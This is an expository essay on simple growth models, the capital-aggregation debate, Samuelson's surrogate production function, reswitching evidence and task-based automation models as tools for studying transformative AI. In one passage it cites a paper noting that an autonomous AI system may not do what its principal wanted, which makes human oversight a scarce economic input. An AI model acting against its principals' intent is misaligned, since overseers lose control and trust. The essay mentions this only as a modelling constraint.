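# Simple Production Models as Approximations for Transformative AI: The Defense and Its Limits

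## Simple growth models and the case for trusting them

Simple growth models describe a whole economy with a handful of equations. The central one is an *aggregate production function*, which gives the economy's total output from its total capital, total labor and level of technology. Capital means things people have made to produce other things, such as factories, trucks, software and the computers that run AI. Economists have fitted such functions to data since the 1920s. More recently, many have used them to study what would happen to growth, wages and the division of income if AI could do most human work.

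The formulas are drastic simplifications. Theorists showed decades ago that a real economy could satisfy them exactly only under conditions that almost never hold. Economists kept using them, and much of what anyone can say today about the long-run economics of AI relies on them.

### Output from capital and labor

A production function, Y = F(K, L), relates a year's output Y to capital K and labor L. Economists usually assume that each extra machine adds to output, but less than the one before it, and that doubling both inputs doubles output ("constant returns to scale"). Trammell and Korinek (2020), in their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, defend constant returns with a thought experiment: doubling the earth, with all its labor and capital, would presumably double output.

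An input's *marginal product* is the amount that one more unit of it adds to output. Where firms compete for workers, the wage should settle at the marginal product of labor, because a firm that paid less would lose its workers to one that paid more. The same reasoning applies to the rent on a machine. The *labor share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, calculated as the wage times the number of workers, divided by total output. The owners of capital receive the rest, which in rich countries has historically stayed near one third.

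The best-known production function is the Cobb-Douglas:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here A is the overall level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted the formula to American data in 1928 and found exponents of 0.25 for capital and 0.75 for labor, close to each input's share of income. *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* (Felipe and McCombie, 2024) recounts this in a critical history of the idea. In a competitive economy with this production function, an input's share of income always equals its exponent. With α at one third, doubling the capital stock raises output by 26 percent but still leaves labor with two thirds of income. The Cobb-Douglas function is therefore poorly suited to studying whether AI will shrink labor's share, because that share can change only if α does. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues,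 2025) notes that economists ran into the same limit when they tried to explain the fall in labor shares across advanced economies since the 1980s.

To get around it they turned to a more general form, which has one more adjustable number. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ percent. A production function in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs has the name CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

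Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a sets how much each input matters. The inputs are *gross complements* when σ is below 1, so a shortage of one limits total output, and *gross substitutes* when σ is above 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

A small example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose an economy has one unit of capital and one of labor, a weight of one half on each, and output of 1, so labor's share is 50 percent. Capital then grows a hundredfold while labor stays fixed.

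| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines almost doubles output, and no further increase could raise output beyond twice its starting level. Workers, who are now scarce relative to machines, receive nearly all the income. With σ at 2, the same hundredfold increase raises output thirtyfold, and the workers' share falls sharply. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the low-σ case with food. Food and other goods substitute poorly for each other, so people spent a larger part of their income on food when it was much scarcer.

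Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, at or below 1 today, though they vary widely with method. Some people worry, and others hope, that AI will raise it.

### Where growth comes from

A production function by itself is a snapshot. Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), turned it into a theory of growth by adding two rules. People save a constant fraction s of output, and those savings become new capital. The labor force grows at a constant rate n. Writing r for capital per worker, Solow derived a single equation:

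change in r = s·F(r, 1) − n·r

The first term is the new capital that each worker's saving provides. The second is the capital that a growing workforce needs to keep each worker as well equipped as before. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, so as r rises, the first term normally flattens out while the second grows linearly, and at some level of r the two are equal. Capital and output per worker then stop rising, so an economy cannot get richer forever just by giving each worker more machines.

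Rich countries have nonetheless grown by something like 2 percent per person a year for a very long time. In the Solow model, the only possible source of this sustained growth is technology that has the same effect as adding workers. Economists measure technology's overall contribution as *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labor does not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent, and capital's share of income is one third. Capital accounts for one percentage point of growth and labor for two thirds of a point, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3 percent. In a 1957 paper, Solow did this calculation for the United States from 1909 to 1949. *AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes between accumulating AI as another kind of capital, which moves an economy along its existing production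 function, and AI that raises TFP, which shifts the function upward.

Solow also drew an exceptional case, in which the saving curve always stays above the straight line. Such an economy is so productive, and saves so much, that capital and output per head increase "beyond all limits" even with no improvement in technology. Solow treated this as one possibility among several, but it has since become central to the literature on AI, because a CES economy with σ above 1 and enough saving behaves this way.

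### Splitting work into tasks

Unlike a formula in K and L, *task-based* models can show which jobs machines take over. A task is a piece of work that production requires, such as welding a chassis or installing brakes. For each task, the firm uses a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves a task from labor to capital. The *automated share*, b, is the fraction of tasks that capital can do.

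Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), restate it with AI in mind and show that it yields a Cobb-Douglas function in which capital's exponent reflects the share of tasks already automated. They then add William Baumol's observation from the 1960s that sectors that improve quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy and slower ones come to dominate. Growth can therefore depend more on what is essential but hard to speed up than on what machines do very well.

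Economists now call such tasks *weak links*. If a product takes ten hours of work and machines eliminate nine of them, output per hour rises tenfold and then stops rising, however good the machines become. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, capital and labor are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks are complements, with a σ across tasks well below 1. As a result, growth in their simulations of future automation speeds up very slowly, even once machines do most of the work.

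### What makes AI transformative

Economists define transformative AI by its effects on the economy. In industrialized countries, labor's share of income and the growth rate of output per person have long been fairly stable. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) calls AI transformative if it breaks one or both of these patterns. The September 2025 revision adds that this happens because capital becomes a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

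Other economists describe transformative AI by what the technology can do. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that they asked participants in a 2025 conference to suspend disbelief and assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. AI could fit this description without meeting the economic definition. If it could not lay pipes or nurse the sick, enough weak links might remain for growth to continue much as before.

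### The aggregation problem

The first problem is how to measure K, since real capital is thousands of different goods. In the 1950s the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson asked in what unit anyone could add them up. Adding up their money values is circular, because the prices of machines depend on the rate of profit, which is one of the things the production function is supposed to explain. Other theorists found that capital goods can be combined only under very strict conditions. Wassily Leontief proved that different machines can be treated as a single quantity only if the rate at which one replaces another does not depend on how much labor is available. Solow himself pointed out that one-ton and two-ton trucks fail this test, because the rate depends on the number of drivers. Franklin Fisher, who worked on the problem from the 1960s to the 1980s, found that under constant returns an economy-wide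 capital stock exists only if all firms have the same production function apart from a coefficient for the efficiency of their capital. An economy-wide measure of labor requires that firms not specialize in the workers they employ, and an economy-wide measure of output requires every firm to make the same goods in the same proportions. Felipe and McCombie, who summarize these results, also describe a 2009 test by Daniel Wilson on firm-level data, which strongly rejected the conditions for a single capital stock. Task models have a similar problem because the list of tasks is not fixed. Web developer and data scientist are recent occupations, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress how hard it is to identify tasks while technology keeps changing them.

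### The defense in four premises

In 1966, Solow called the aggregate production function either "an illuminating parable" or a device for handling data, to be dropped when something better came along. In 1977, he, Fisher and James Kearl judged such functions "too useful to pass up" for many problems, but advised economists to use them cautiously. Felipe and McCombie find that conclusion surprising given what Fisher had proved, and they have a point, because a function's usefulness is not enough reason to believe its results.

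A better argument is available. No single author sets it out in full, so what follows is a reconstruction from several of them.

1. A false assumption is harmless if it does not drive the answer.
2. Some questions about AI turn on a few features of the economy, chiefly whether machines can replace the input that is scarce.
3. The effects of those features persist across many forms of model.
4. So economists may trust the models on those questions, and not on dates and sizes.

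The defense starts from a premise in Solow's 1956 paper, which begins, "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." Solow argued that a good theorist simplifies in ways that have little effect on the results. He called an assumption "crucial" if the results depend sensitively on it, and required such assumptions to be reasonably realistic. He was criticizing the growth model of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which production needs capital and labor in fixed proportions. If such an economy saves 10 percent of its output and needs four units of capital for each unit of output, its capital grows by 2.5 percent a year. Unemployment then keeps rising if the labor force grows by 3 percent, and idle machines accumulate if it grows by 2 percent. These imbalances disappeared when Solow allowed some substitution between capital and labor, which showed that they had come from the doubtful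 assumption of fixed proportions.

Whether an assumption is crucial depends on the question. Solow's example is transport costs. David Ricardo could ignore them in his theory of trade, but Johann Heinrich von Thünen could not, because he studied where different kinds of farming are located around a town. For the same reason, treating all capital as one lump is not harmless in every study. It would make a study of which machines firms will buy next year useless.

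Fisher rejected the defense that aggregate production functions are good approximations. He argued that they could closely approximate the true technical relations only if the economy came close to meeting the aggregation conditions, and that there is no sensible reason to suppose it does. This is a strong objection to taking numerical estimates from a fitted function, but a weaker one to the claim that a result has the same direction under many different models of production. That claim can hold even if none of the models is nearly true.

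The large questions about AI depend on whether an economy can manufacture its own labor. Korinek, in slides on the economics of advanced AI, divides economic history by what limited output. In the Malthusian age it was land, because the population could grow while the supply of land stayed fixed. In the industrial age it has been labor, because factories can multiply much faster than workers. If AI and robots can do what workers do, the economy can manufacture labor too, and it is no longer the bottleneck. Output can then be invested in more machines, which produce more output, without the wait for a new generation of workers to grow up. Aggregate models represent this feature as a σ between capital and labor that rises above 1, and task models represent the same feature as an automated share that reaches 1.

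The list of features may be incomplete. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that recent macroeconomic models assume that whatever a machine does turns into economic value without friction. Someone has to delegate the work, and an autonomous system may not do what its principal wanted. If the capacity to oversee machines is itself scarce and hard to automate, models without it omit the constraint that matters. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object instead that the production-function approach ignores demand, and that households do not buy proportionally more of everything as they grow richer. An advocate of the models can reply that oversight is one more weak link and add it, but this concedes that someone had to notice the omission first.

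Current authors are most confident about the claim of persistence. Trammell and Korinek begin with a general production function in capital and labor and recall why growth has so far depended on technology that makes workers more productive. They then write that "regardless of the microfoundation" the central question is whether AI will let capital substitute closely enough for labor. A *microfoundation* is the account of individual firms, goods and choices from which an aggregate relation is supposed to follow, so they are setting the aggregation problem aside. Their support for doing so is the survey that follows, in which faster growth and a falling labor share appear in one model after another, though the effect on wages varies.

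Two papers independently support treating the aggregate function this way. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) derives the function's properties, rather than assuming the function, from an economy of many different producers who buy from one another. The aggregate function is then a *reduced form*, the relation that remains once the details have been solved out. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows more narrowly that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can add up to a CES economy if the differences among them follow a suitable pattern. Both results show that a smooth aggregate can arise even when no firm resembles it, which removes one reason for dismissing the whole approach, but neither shows that actual economies fit the pattern.

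Still, many of the models that economists compare make the same questionable assumption that capital is a single K. They differ only in the shape of F, the number of sectors or the treatment of research. Trammell and Korinek do consider an economy where machines and consumer goods have different production functions, and in a special case it combines rapid growth with a constant labor share. They set this case aside because it requires an exact Cobb-Douglas form for consumer goods. That seems reasonable, but the case also shows that splitting up the single good can change a model's results.

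The equations also show why the size of the predicted growth should be treated with caution. A 2026 technical note from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization, models the fully automated economy as Y = qK, where Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machine capital, and q is the yearly output of one unit of that capital. Growth is then sq − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. If q is 0.5 and δ is 5 percent, an economy that invests a quarter of its output grows at 7.5 percent a year, and one that invests half grows at 20 percent. The model clearly implies that labor no longer limits growth in either case. But which growth rate to expect depends on investment behavior that nobody has observed in such an economy, and on whether land, energy or materials run short first. The equation also gives no dates for any of this.

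Economists still publish numbers from such models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces GDP, wages and unemployment to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. The modelers supply the path of AI capabilities as an input.

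## The surrogate production function

Most growth models contain a single capital aggregate, K, yet the aggregation theorems imply that almost no real economy has one. Paul Samuelson tried to get around this in *Parable and Realism in Capital Theory* (1962). He started from an economy with many kinds of machine and no K, and set out to show that its output, wages and profits could match those of an imaginary economy with one uniform kind of capital, which he called "jelly". The jelly economy's production function is his *surrogate production function*. If the match held in general, Joan Robinson's question about the units of capital would matter much less, because economists could get correct results about the real economy from the imaginary one.

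### From many machines to one function

Samuelson's economy produces one consumption good, say corn. Its firms share a "book of blueprints", a list of ways to produce corn, each of which needs workers and its own kind of machine in fixed proportions. Workers make each kind of machine using machines of the same kind. A *technique* combines a way of growing corn with the way of making the machine it needs. No technique has a smooth production function of its own, because an extra machine without an extra worker adds nothing. Fratini, in *Garegnani e la critica della funzione “surrogata” della produzione*, reconstructs the argument from the published paper and an earlier typescript.

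Consider an economy that has used one technique for a long time. Let y be its output of corn per worker, w the wage in corn, and j the value, also in corn, of the machines that each worker uses. The profit rate r is the yearly return on that value. Competition leaves no income other than wages and this return, so y = w + rj, or

w = y − rj

This is the technique's *wage-profit line*. It gives the highest wage that firms using the technique can afford at each profit rate. Samuelson assumed that j is the same at every profit rate, so the graph is a straight line that starts at y and falls with slope j.

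Samuelson next drew the lines for all the techniques on one graph. At any given profit rate, firms with the highest line can outbid the others for workers, so the economy ends up on the upper edge of the whole bundle, its *envelope*. With a handful of techniques the envelope has corners. With a great many it comes close to a smooth curve that sags toward the origin, and the line of the technique in use just touches the curve at each point. The slope of the envelope therefore equals the slope of that line, so anyone who knows the envelope can read off capital per worker:

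dw/dr = −j

Since y = w + rj, a small change in the profit rate changes output per worker by dy = dw + j dr + r dj. The first two terms cancel because dw = −j dr, leaving dy = r dj. The marginal product of capital, dy/dj, therefore equals the profit rate r. Samuelson thus derived the relation that Solow's growth model assumes, starting from techniques that have no marginal product of capital.

If the book contains a technique for every value of j, and output per worker with each technique is the cube root of j, the envelope is exactly that of a Cobb-Douglas economy in which capital's share is one third. The envelope also shows how income divides between profits and wages. Brown (1980) explains in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* that when the profit rate rises by 1 percent, the percentage by which the wage falls equals the ratio of profits to wages.

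### An example with two techniques

Suppose machines never wear out. With technique A, one worker and two A-machines can produce either one unit of corn a year or one new A-machine a year. Corn and machines need the same inputs, so a machine always costs one unit of corn. Each worker uses capital worth two units of corn, and the wage-profit line is w = 1 − 2r.

Technique B is more mechanized. Making a unit of corn takes 0.8 of a worker and four B-machines, and so does making a new B-machine. That is five machines and 1.25 units of corn per worker, so w = 1.25 − 5r.

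| Profit rate | Wage with A | Wage with B | Technique in use | Capital per worker | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.00 | B | 5 | 1.25 |
| 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.83 | either | 2 or 5 | 1 or 1.25 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.75 | A | 2 | 1 |

The lines cross at a profit rate of 8.3 percent. Below that rate firms use B, which needs more capital per worker, and above it they use A. An economy that uses B instead of A has three more units of capital per worker and produces 0.25 more units of corn per worker, a return of 0.25/3, or 8.3 percent. So the extra capital earns exactly the profit rate at which firms switch, just as it would in an economy with one kind of capital and a smooth production function.

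### The assumption behind the straight lines

The example depends on corn and machine production using machines and workers in the same proportion. Suppose instead that growing corn takes many machines per worker and making machines takes few. A higher profit rate then raises the cost of corn by more than the cost of a machine, so machines become cheaper in terms of corn. The value of capital per worker changes even though the number of machines does not, and the wage-profit line becomes a curve. Its slope is now −j − r(dj/dr) instead of −j, so the envelope's slope no longer gives capital per worker. *Best techniques leave little room for substitution* (Kersting and Schefold, 2021) calls the resulting error *declination*.

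The Italian economist Pierangelo Garegnani saw the problem while Samuelson's paper was still a typescript. He spent 1961–62 at MIT and gave Samuelson and Solow a critical note that winter. Garegnani argued that economists could construct the surrogate only where they did not need it. If producing corn and producing machines always take inputs in the same proportions, the different machines might as well be different quantities of corn. Such an economy in effect has only one good, and nobody had doubted that a one-good economy has an ordinary production function. When the proportions differ, economists do need a surrogate, but the construction fails. Kersting and Schefold point out that it could still work by numerical coincidence, a small exception that Garegnani overlooked.

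The assumption also had the awkward implication that goods exchange in proportion to the labor it takes to produce them, which is the labor theory of value of Ricardo and Marx. Samuelson had mocked this theory in his typescript, writing that any New England professor who still defended it as a useful approximation would seem "a little peculiar or stubborn". Garegnani replied that Samuelson was now in that professor's position. As Fratini documents, the professor is missing from the version published in 1962. Samuelson claimed much less there than the paper's reputation suggests. He wrote, "I cut my losses", and offered the surrogate only to show that physical differences among machines "need not lead to qualitatively new behavior patterns". In a footnote, he thanked Garegnani for saving him from the false conjecture that he could relax the assumption and keep many of the results.

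### Reswitching

Garegnani's note also contained a graph in which one technique is the most profitable at low profit rates, loses its place to others, and becomes the most profitable again at high rates. Economists call this *reswitching*. Keep technique A from the example, and replace B with a technique C whose two branches of production differ sharply. A unit of corn takes half a worker and 4.5 C-machines, while a new C-machine takes 1.5 workers and one C-machine. Working out the prices gives

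w = (1 − r)/(0.5 + 6.25r)

This curve crosses A's straight line twice, at profit rates of 10 and 40 percent.

| Profit rate | Wage with A | Wage with C | Technique in use | Value of capital per worker | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.17 | C | 16.6 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.36 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 0.17 | C | 4.1 | 2 |

No surrogate production function can fit this table. An economy with a profit rate of 45 percent has twice as much capital per worker as one at 25 percent, but in Samuelson's construction a higher profit rate always goes with less capital. Economists call this *reverse capital deepening*. Each worker using technique C has the same nine machines and produces the same two units of corn in the top and bottom rows, but the machines are worth 16.6 units in one row and 4.1 in the other. Someone who read capital per worker from the slope of the envelope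 at 45 percent would get about 0.6. We also can't say how much more capital C needs than A without specifying the profit rate.

The frequency of reversals also affects practical conclusions. Many economists expect lower wages to lead firms to use techniques that employ more people. Schefold (2023) notes in *The rarity of reswitching explained* that if reversals were as common as normal switches, a wage cut would bring in labor-saving techniques about as often as labor-using ones, so its effect on employment would be uncertain.

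### What Samuelson conceded

In 1965 Samuelson's student David Levhari published a proof that reswitching could not happen in an economy where every industry depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. Luigi Pasinetti and others showed with counterexamples that the proof was wrong, and in November 1966 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* ran a symposium on the question.

Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, accepted that the critics were right and gave a simple example of his own. One technique uses seven units of labor two years before the product is ready. Another uses two units three years before and six units one year before. With interest, the first costs 7(1 + r)² and the second costs 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r). At 20 percent interest the first technique is cheaper, at 10.1 against 10.7. At 75 percent the second is cheaper, at 21.2 against 21.4. At 110 percent the first is cheaper again,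 at 30.9 against 31.1. The first is cheaper at low rates because it uses less labor in total, and at very high rates because the second ties up two units of labor for three years, so neither technique is simply the more capital-intensive one.

Samuelson concluded that the old story, in which a lower interest rate always leads to more mechanized and more productive techniques, "cannot be universally valid". But he suspected that a modern economy has so many techniques that it will normally show diminishing returns to capital anyway, though he warned that the empirical question was not easy. *The Reswitching Question*, an Austrian-school article in Mises Daily, emphasizes that suspicion. It was only a guess, though, and Samuelson did not retract his concession. In a 1989 essay quoted by Vienneau (2008), he wrote that he had "wrongly" taken for granted that output per worker must fall as the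 interest rate rises. He also disagreed with economists who found Robinson's criticisms tedious.

Brown finds that one property of the one-capital economy holds very generally. For a given book of blueprints, a higher profit rate means a lower wage, and this is true in the reswitching table as well. Other properties fail in general. For example, capital per worker does not always fall as the profit rate rises, and consumption per worker does not always rise with capital per worker. Growth models with a single K depend on both of these properties.

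One defense was that good theory had never needed K. Christopher Bliss, who handled Garegnani's paper for the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1968, told him that modern general equilibrium theory treats each machine as a separate good and never adds them up, so an attack on Samuelson did not affect it. That was a fair defense of general equilibrium theory, but it does not defend growth models that use a single K.

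### Are the lines nearly straight?

After 1966 the surrogate could be defended only as an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how sharply the wage-profit curves of real economies bend. Bertram Schefold, who had once expected reversals to be about as common as normal switches, tested the idea with Zonghie Han in 2006. They used 32 input-output tables, which record how much each of 36 industries buys from every other. They compared the tables in pairs, assuming that each industry could use the method from either table. This gives 2^36, or about 69 billion, possible techniques for each of the 496 pairs. Slightly under 4 percent of the switches on the envelopes showed reverse capital deepening or a similar anomaly in the use of labor.

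Schefold (2009), in *Approximate Surrogate Production Functions*, offers an explanation. Curves bend because a change in the profit rate alters relative prices. If every industry buys a broad and haphazard mix of inputs, costs rise by similar proportions everywhere and relative prices move little. The mathematics concerns the eigenvalues of the input-output table, numbers that govern how a price change in one industry spreads to the rest. The largest eigenvalue fixes the highest profit rate the economy could pay, R. The others are responsible for the more complicated bends, and mathematicians have proved that in random tables they shrink toward zero as the number of industries grows. When they are negligible, the wage, as a fraction of its level at zero profit, is

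w = (R − r)/(R − zr)

z depends on the basket of goods in which economists measure the wage. If z is 0, the curve is a straight line. If z is 0.2, the curve bends gently, and the wage at half the maximum profit rate is 56 percent of its highest level instead of 50 percent.

Real tables are only partly random. In ten German tables with 68 industries each, half of the eigenvalues were less than about 15 percent of the largest one, but a few were much bigger. Schefold concluded that an approximate surrogate exists "only locally", for techniques that resemble each other and for modest changes in wages and profits. He acknowledged that the approximation fails when substitution between capital and labor is large, which is when substitution is most interesting. He also found no reason for the elasticity of substitution to stay constant. His result therefore does not support calculations that multiply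 capital a hundredfold along a CES function with a fixed σ.

Later work made reswitching seem even rarer but revealed a new problem for the surrogate. Schefold proved in 2023 that, under several alternative assumptions about prices and methods, the probability that a given switch is followed by a second one tends to zero as the number of industries grows. Kersting and Schefold had earlier expected that, of s techniques in the book, about two thirds of the natural logarithm of s would reach the envelope. For 69 billion techniques that is only about 17, and Han and Schefold had found about ten. Over the range of profit rates that matters in practice, Kersting and Schefold expected one or two techniques with nearly the same capital per worker. A change in wages would then cause almost no substitution between capital and labor, so the surrogate would exist but be of little use. Major changes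 of technique would come from new blueprints instead.

### Zambelli's tests

Stefano Zambelli reached a much more negative conclusion with a larger dataset in *The Aggregate Production Function is NOT Neoclassical* (2017). He used tables for 30 countries and 31 industries from 1995 to 2011, and treated each country's production method in each industry and year as a blueprint. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred capital from the shape of the wage-profit curves, but Zambelli computed the envelope and then valued the machines and materials directly at the prices corresponding to each profit rate. He tested whether capital per worker, for each unit of output, falls as the profit rate rises, as it would in an economy with one kind of capital.

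He answered the question for 576 aggregate production functions, using different outputs, units of measurement and years. In some he held the physical output fixed. In others he held only its value fixed and let its composition change. These are some of his results for the whole period:

| Net output and unit of value | Share of profit rates at which the ratio falls, physical output fixed | Same share, value of output fixed |
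|---|---|---|
| Food, beverages and tobacco | 100% | 95% |
| Construction | 62% | 82% |
| Agriculture | 41% | 58% |
| Retail trade | 15% | 16% |
| All 31 industries combined | 97% | 79% |

Zambelli also examined the individual industries within the aggregates. With physical output fixed, on average fewer than one of the 31 industries behaved as the theory requires at every profit rate. He concluded that the neoclassical production function describes "something that does not exist".

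Schefold cites a recount by Jakob Kalb of the same envelopes, in which fewer than 2 percent of switches showed reverse capital deepening. This is compatible with Zambelli's finding because Kalb counted only changes of technique, while Zambelli's ratio also moves when the technique stays the same and prices change. Price changes alone can make the slope of the envelope differ from capital per worker, so a low rate of reverse capital deepening at switches is not enough to establish a surrogate production function.

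Some of Zambelli's tests are stricter than they need to be. A surrogate is a claim about totals, so it can hold even if retail trade, taken alone, violates it. The combined basket is therefore the fairest test, and there the ratio falls over most of the range. In single years it falls over 76 to 99 percent of the range with physical output fixed, and over 65 to 89 percent with the value of output fixed. The relation is much less exact than the one Samuelson derived, but it is far from random. A falling ratio is necessary for a surrogate, but it does not show that capital's marginal product equals the profit rate.

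### How much the tables can settle

Petri (2025), in *The Cambridge Critique and Professor Schefold*, doubts that input-output tables can answer the question. They record the methods industries use, but the envelope depends on every method firms could adopt. They also group very different products together, such as those of farming, forestry and fishing, which averages away differences in how production uses capital. And since the tables record money values, a "unit" of steel is a dollar's worth of steel. If steel is expensive in one country and cheap in another, the same physical method will look like two different ones. This objection counts against Zambelli's results as much as Schefold's.

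The tables also treat every production process as taking one year. Petri considers a good that costs one unit to make and then ripens for ten years. It must sell for 2.6 units at a profit rate of 10 percent and for 6.2 at 20 percent, although the labor in it is the same. He adds that firms often improve a product by first developing a better instrument, which then needs more upkeep near the end of production. These costs fall both early and late, as in one of the techniques in Samuelson's 1966 example, so reswitching may be more common than the tables suggest.

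Petri also rejects assigning a probability to reswitching. Schefold treats the possible methods as if they were drawn at random from all the mathematically admissible ones, but engineers do not look for methods that way, and many admissible methods are absurd, such as baking bread without flour. This is a strong objection to using Schefold's theorems as evidence about real industries, but it does not affect the counts from actual tables. Those counts have defects, but Petri has no better ones. Settling the matter would require physical data on the methods that firms considered and rejected, which Petri thinks are impossible to collect.

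Samuelson's paper proves that an economy can have many kinds of machine and still behave as if it had one, so variety among capital goods does not by itself make an aggregate production function impossible. But the proof covers a special case that no real economy matches. How close real economies come to it is still an open question, and the evidence so far supports at most the claim that they tend to fit it roughly when changes are modest.

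Even a perfect surrogate would leave two problems. Outside the special case, the circularity behind Robinson's question remains, because growth models take as given a capital stock whose value depends on the profit rate. Petri and Schefold agree on this in pure theory but differ over whether applied economists may ignore it. The surrogate function also compares economies that have long been settled at different profit rates, not one economy as it moves from technique A to technique B. During that move, workers would still have to build the B-machines to replace the A-machines, which are useless with the new technique.

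## How a task model produces an aggregate production function

Samuelson tried to derive an economy-wide production function from many kinds of machine. Economists who study automation usually start from many kinds of work instead, and assume only one kind of capital. They can then derive a CES function in a few lines of algebra. The derivation also shows that automation changes the function in nearly the opposite way from what most people would guess.

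### From a list of tasks to a CES function

Aghion and colleagues and Trammell and Korinek use almost the same model. Production requires a very large number of small tasks, numbered along a line from 0 to 1. If X(i) is the quantity of task i that the economy performs, total output is

Y = [∫ X(i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between capital and labor. Both papers set it below 1, so a shortage of any task limits output, however much of the others is done. When σ is 0.5, for instance, ρ is −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the task quantities, an average that stays low if some of the quantities are low.

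One unit of labor performs one unit of any task. One unit of capital performs one unit of any task in the automated share, b, and cannot do the others. Suppose capital is plentiful enough for firms to use only machines wherever machines can do the job. All tasks matter equally, so firms do best to spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and labor evenly over the rest. Each automated task then gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) units of labor. Output is therefore

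Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the b's gives

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where A = b^(1/(σ−1)) and B = (1 − b)^(1/(σ−1))

This is a CES function of capital and labor, in which the individual tasks now appear only through b. Economists call A the *capital-augmenting* term, because doubling it has the same effect on output as doubling the number of machines. B is the *labor-augmenting* term.

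If σ is exactly 1, the same steps lead to Zeira's Cobb-Douglas function, in which capital's exponent, α, equals b. Aghion and colleagues moved away from this case because it fits history badly. Machines have taken over one task after another for two centuries, so capital's share of income and the growth rate should both have risen throughout. In this model, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of overall technology. If g is 1 percent, an increase in α from one third to one half raises growth from 1.5 to 2 percent. Growth and capital's share have in fact been fairly stable, which a model with σ below 1 can explain. Automation still raises capital's share, but Baumol's mechanism lowers it again as capital accumulates and automated goods become cheaper.

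### Why automation acts like extra workers

Automation lowers A, even though it widens the range of things that capital can do. As b rises from 0 to 1, A falls from infinity to 1, while B rises from 1 to infinity. Aghion and colleagues call automation labor-augmenting and capital-depleting, and admit that the result is surprising.

If the supply of labor were unlimited, only the automated tasks would limit output, which would equal AK. Automating more tasks lowers this limit, because firms have to spread the same machines across more tasks. If machines were unlimited instead, output would equal BL. Automation raises that limit, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks.

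In an economy with σ = 0.5, three units of capital and one unit of labor, the production function simplifies to 1/Y = b²/3 + (1 − b)².

| Automated share (b) | Capital per automated task | Labor per other task | A | B | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 1.33 | 16 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.78 | 6.25 | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
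| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 1.78 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Raising b from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts output from 3 to 4. At the start, each automated task gets six units of capital, while each task done by workers gets only two units of labor, so the workers' tasks limit output. Firms then move a third of their capital into the newly automated tasks, and the half of the workforce that used to do them moves to the tasks that still need workers. Capital per automated task falls to four units, and labor per remaining task rises to four.

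At that point K/b equals L/(1 − b), no task is scarcer than any other, and further automation adds nothing. Suppose machines become able to do 90 percent of the tasks. If firms used only machines for those tasks, output would fall to 3.57, because the machines' tasks would then be scarcer than the workers'. Firms would instead keep some workers in tasks that machines could also do. Every task would again get four units, and output would be K + L, or 4. The full production function therefore has two parts. It is CES when K/b is at least L/(1 − b). Otherwise it is K + L, and machines and workers are perfect substitutes. The same comparison also separates growth regimes.

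The wage in the table rises until machines do half of the tasks and then falls, even though automation is labor-augmenting throughout. Trammell and Korinek explain that an extra worker becomes more valuable when labor concentrates on fewer tasks, provided that capital is abundant. The capital stock in the example is fixed, so capital becomes less abundant as it is spread over more tasks. We therefore can't tell from a rise in B alone whether wages will rise.

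Automation could still be a source of the labor-augmenting technology that sustains growth in Solow's theory. If firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.5, B grows by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year. Workers' share of tasks approaches zero, but they still receive about two thirds of income because their work is essential and expensive. These results depend on tasks being complements. If σ were above 1, automation would be capital-augmenting instead.

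### When tasks differ

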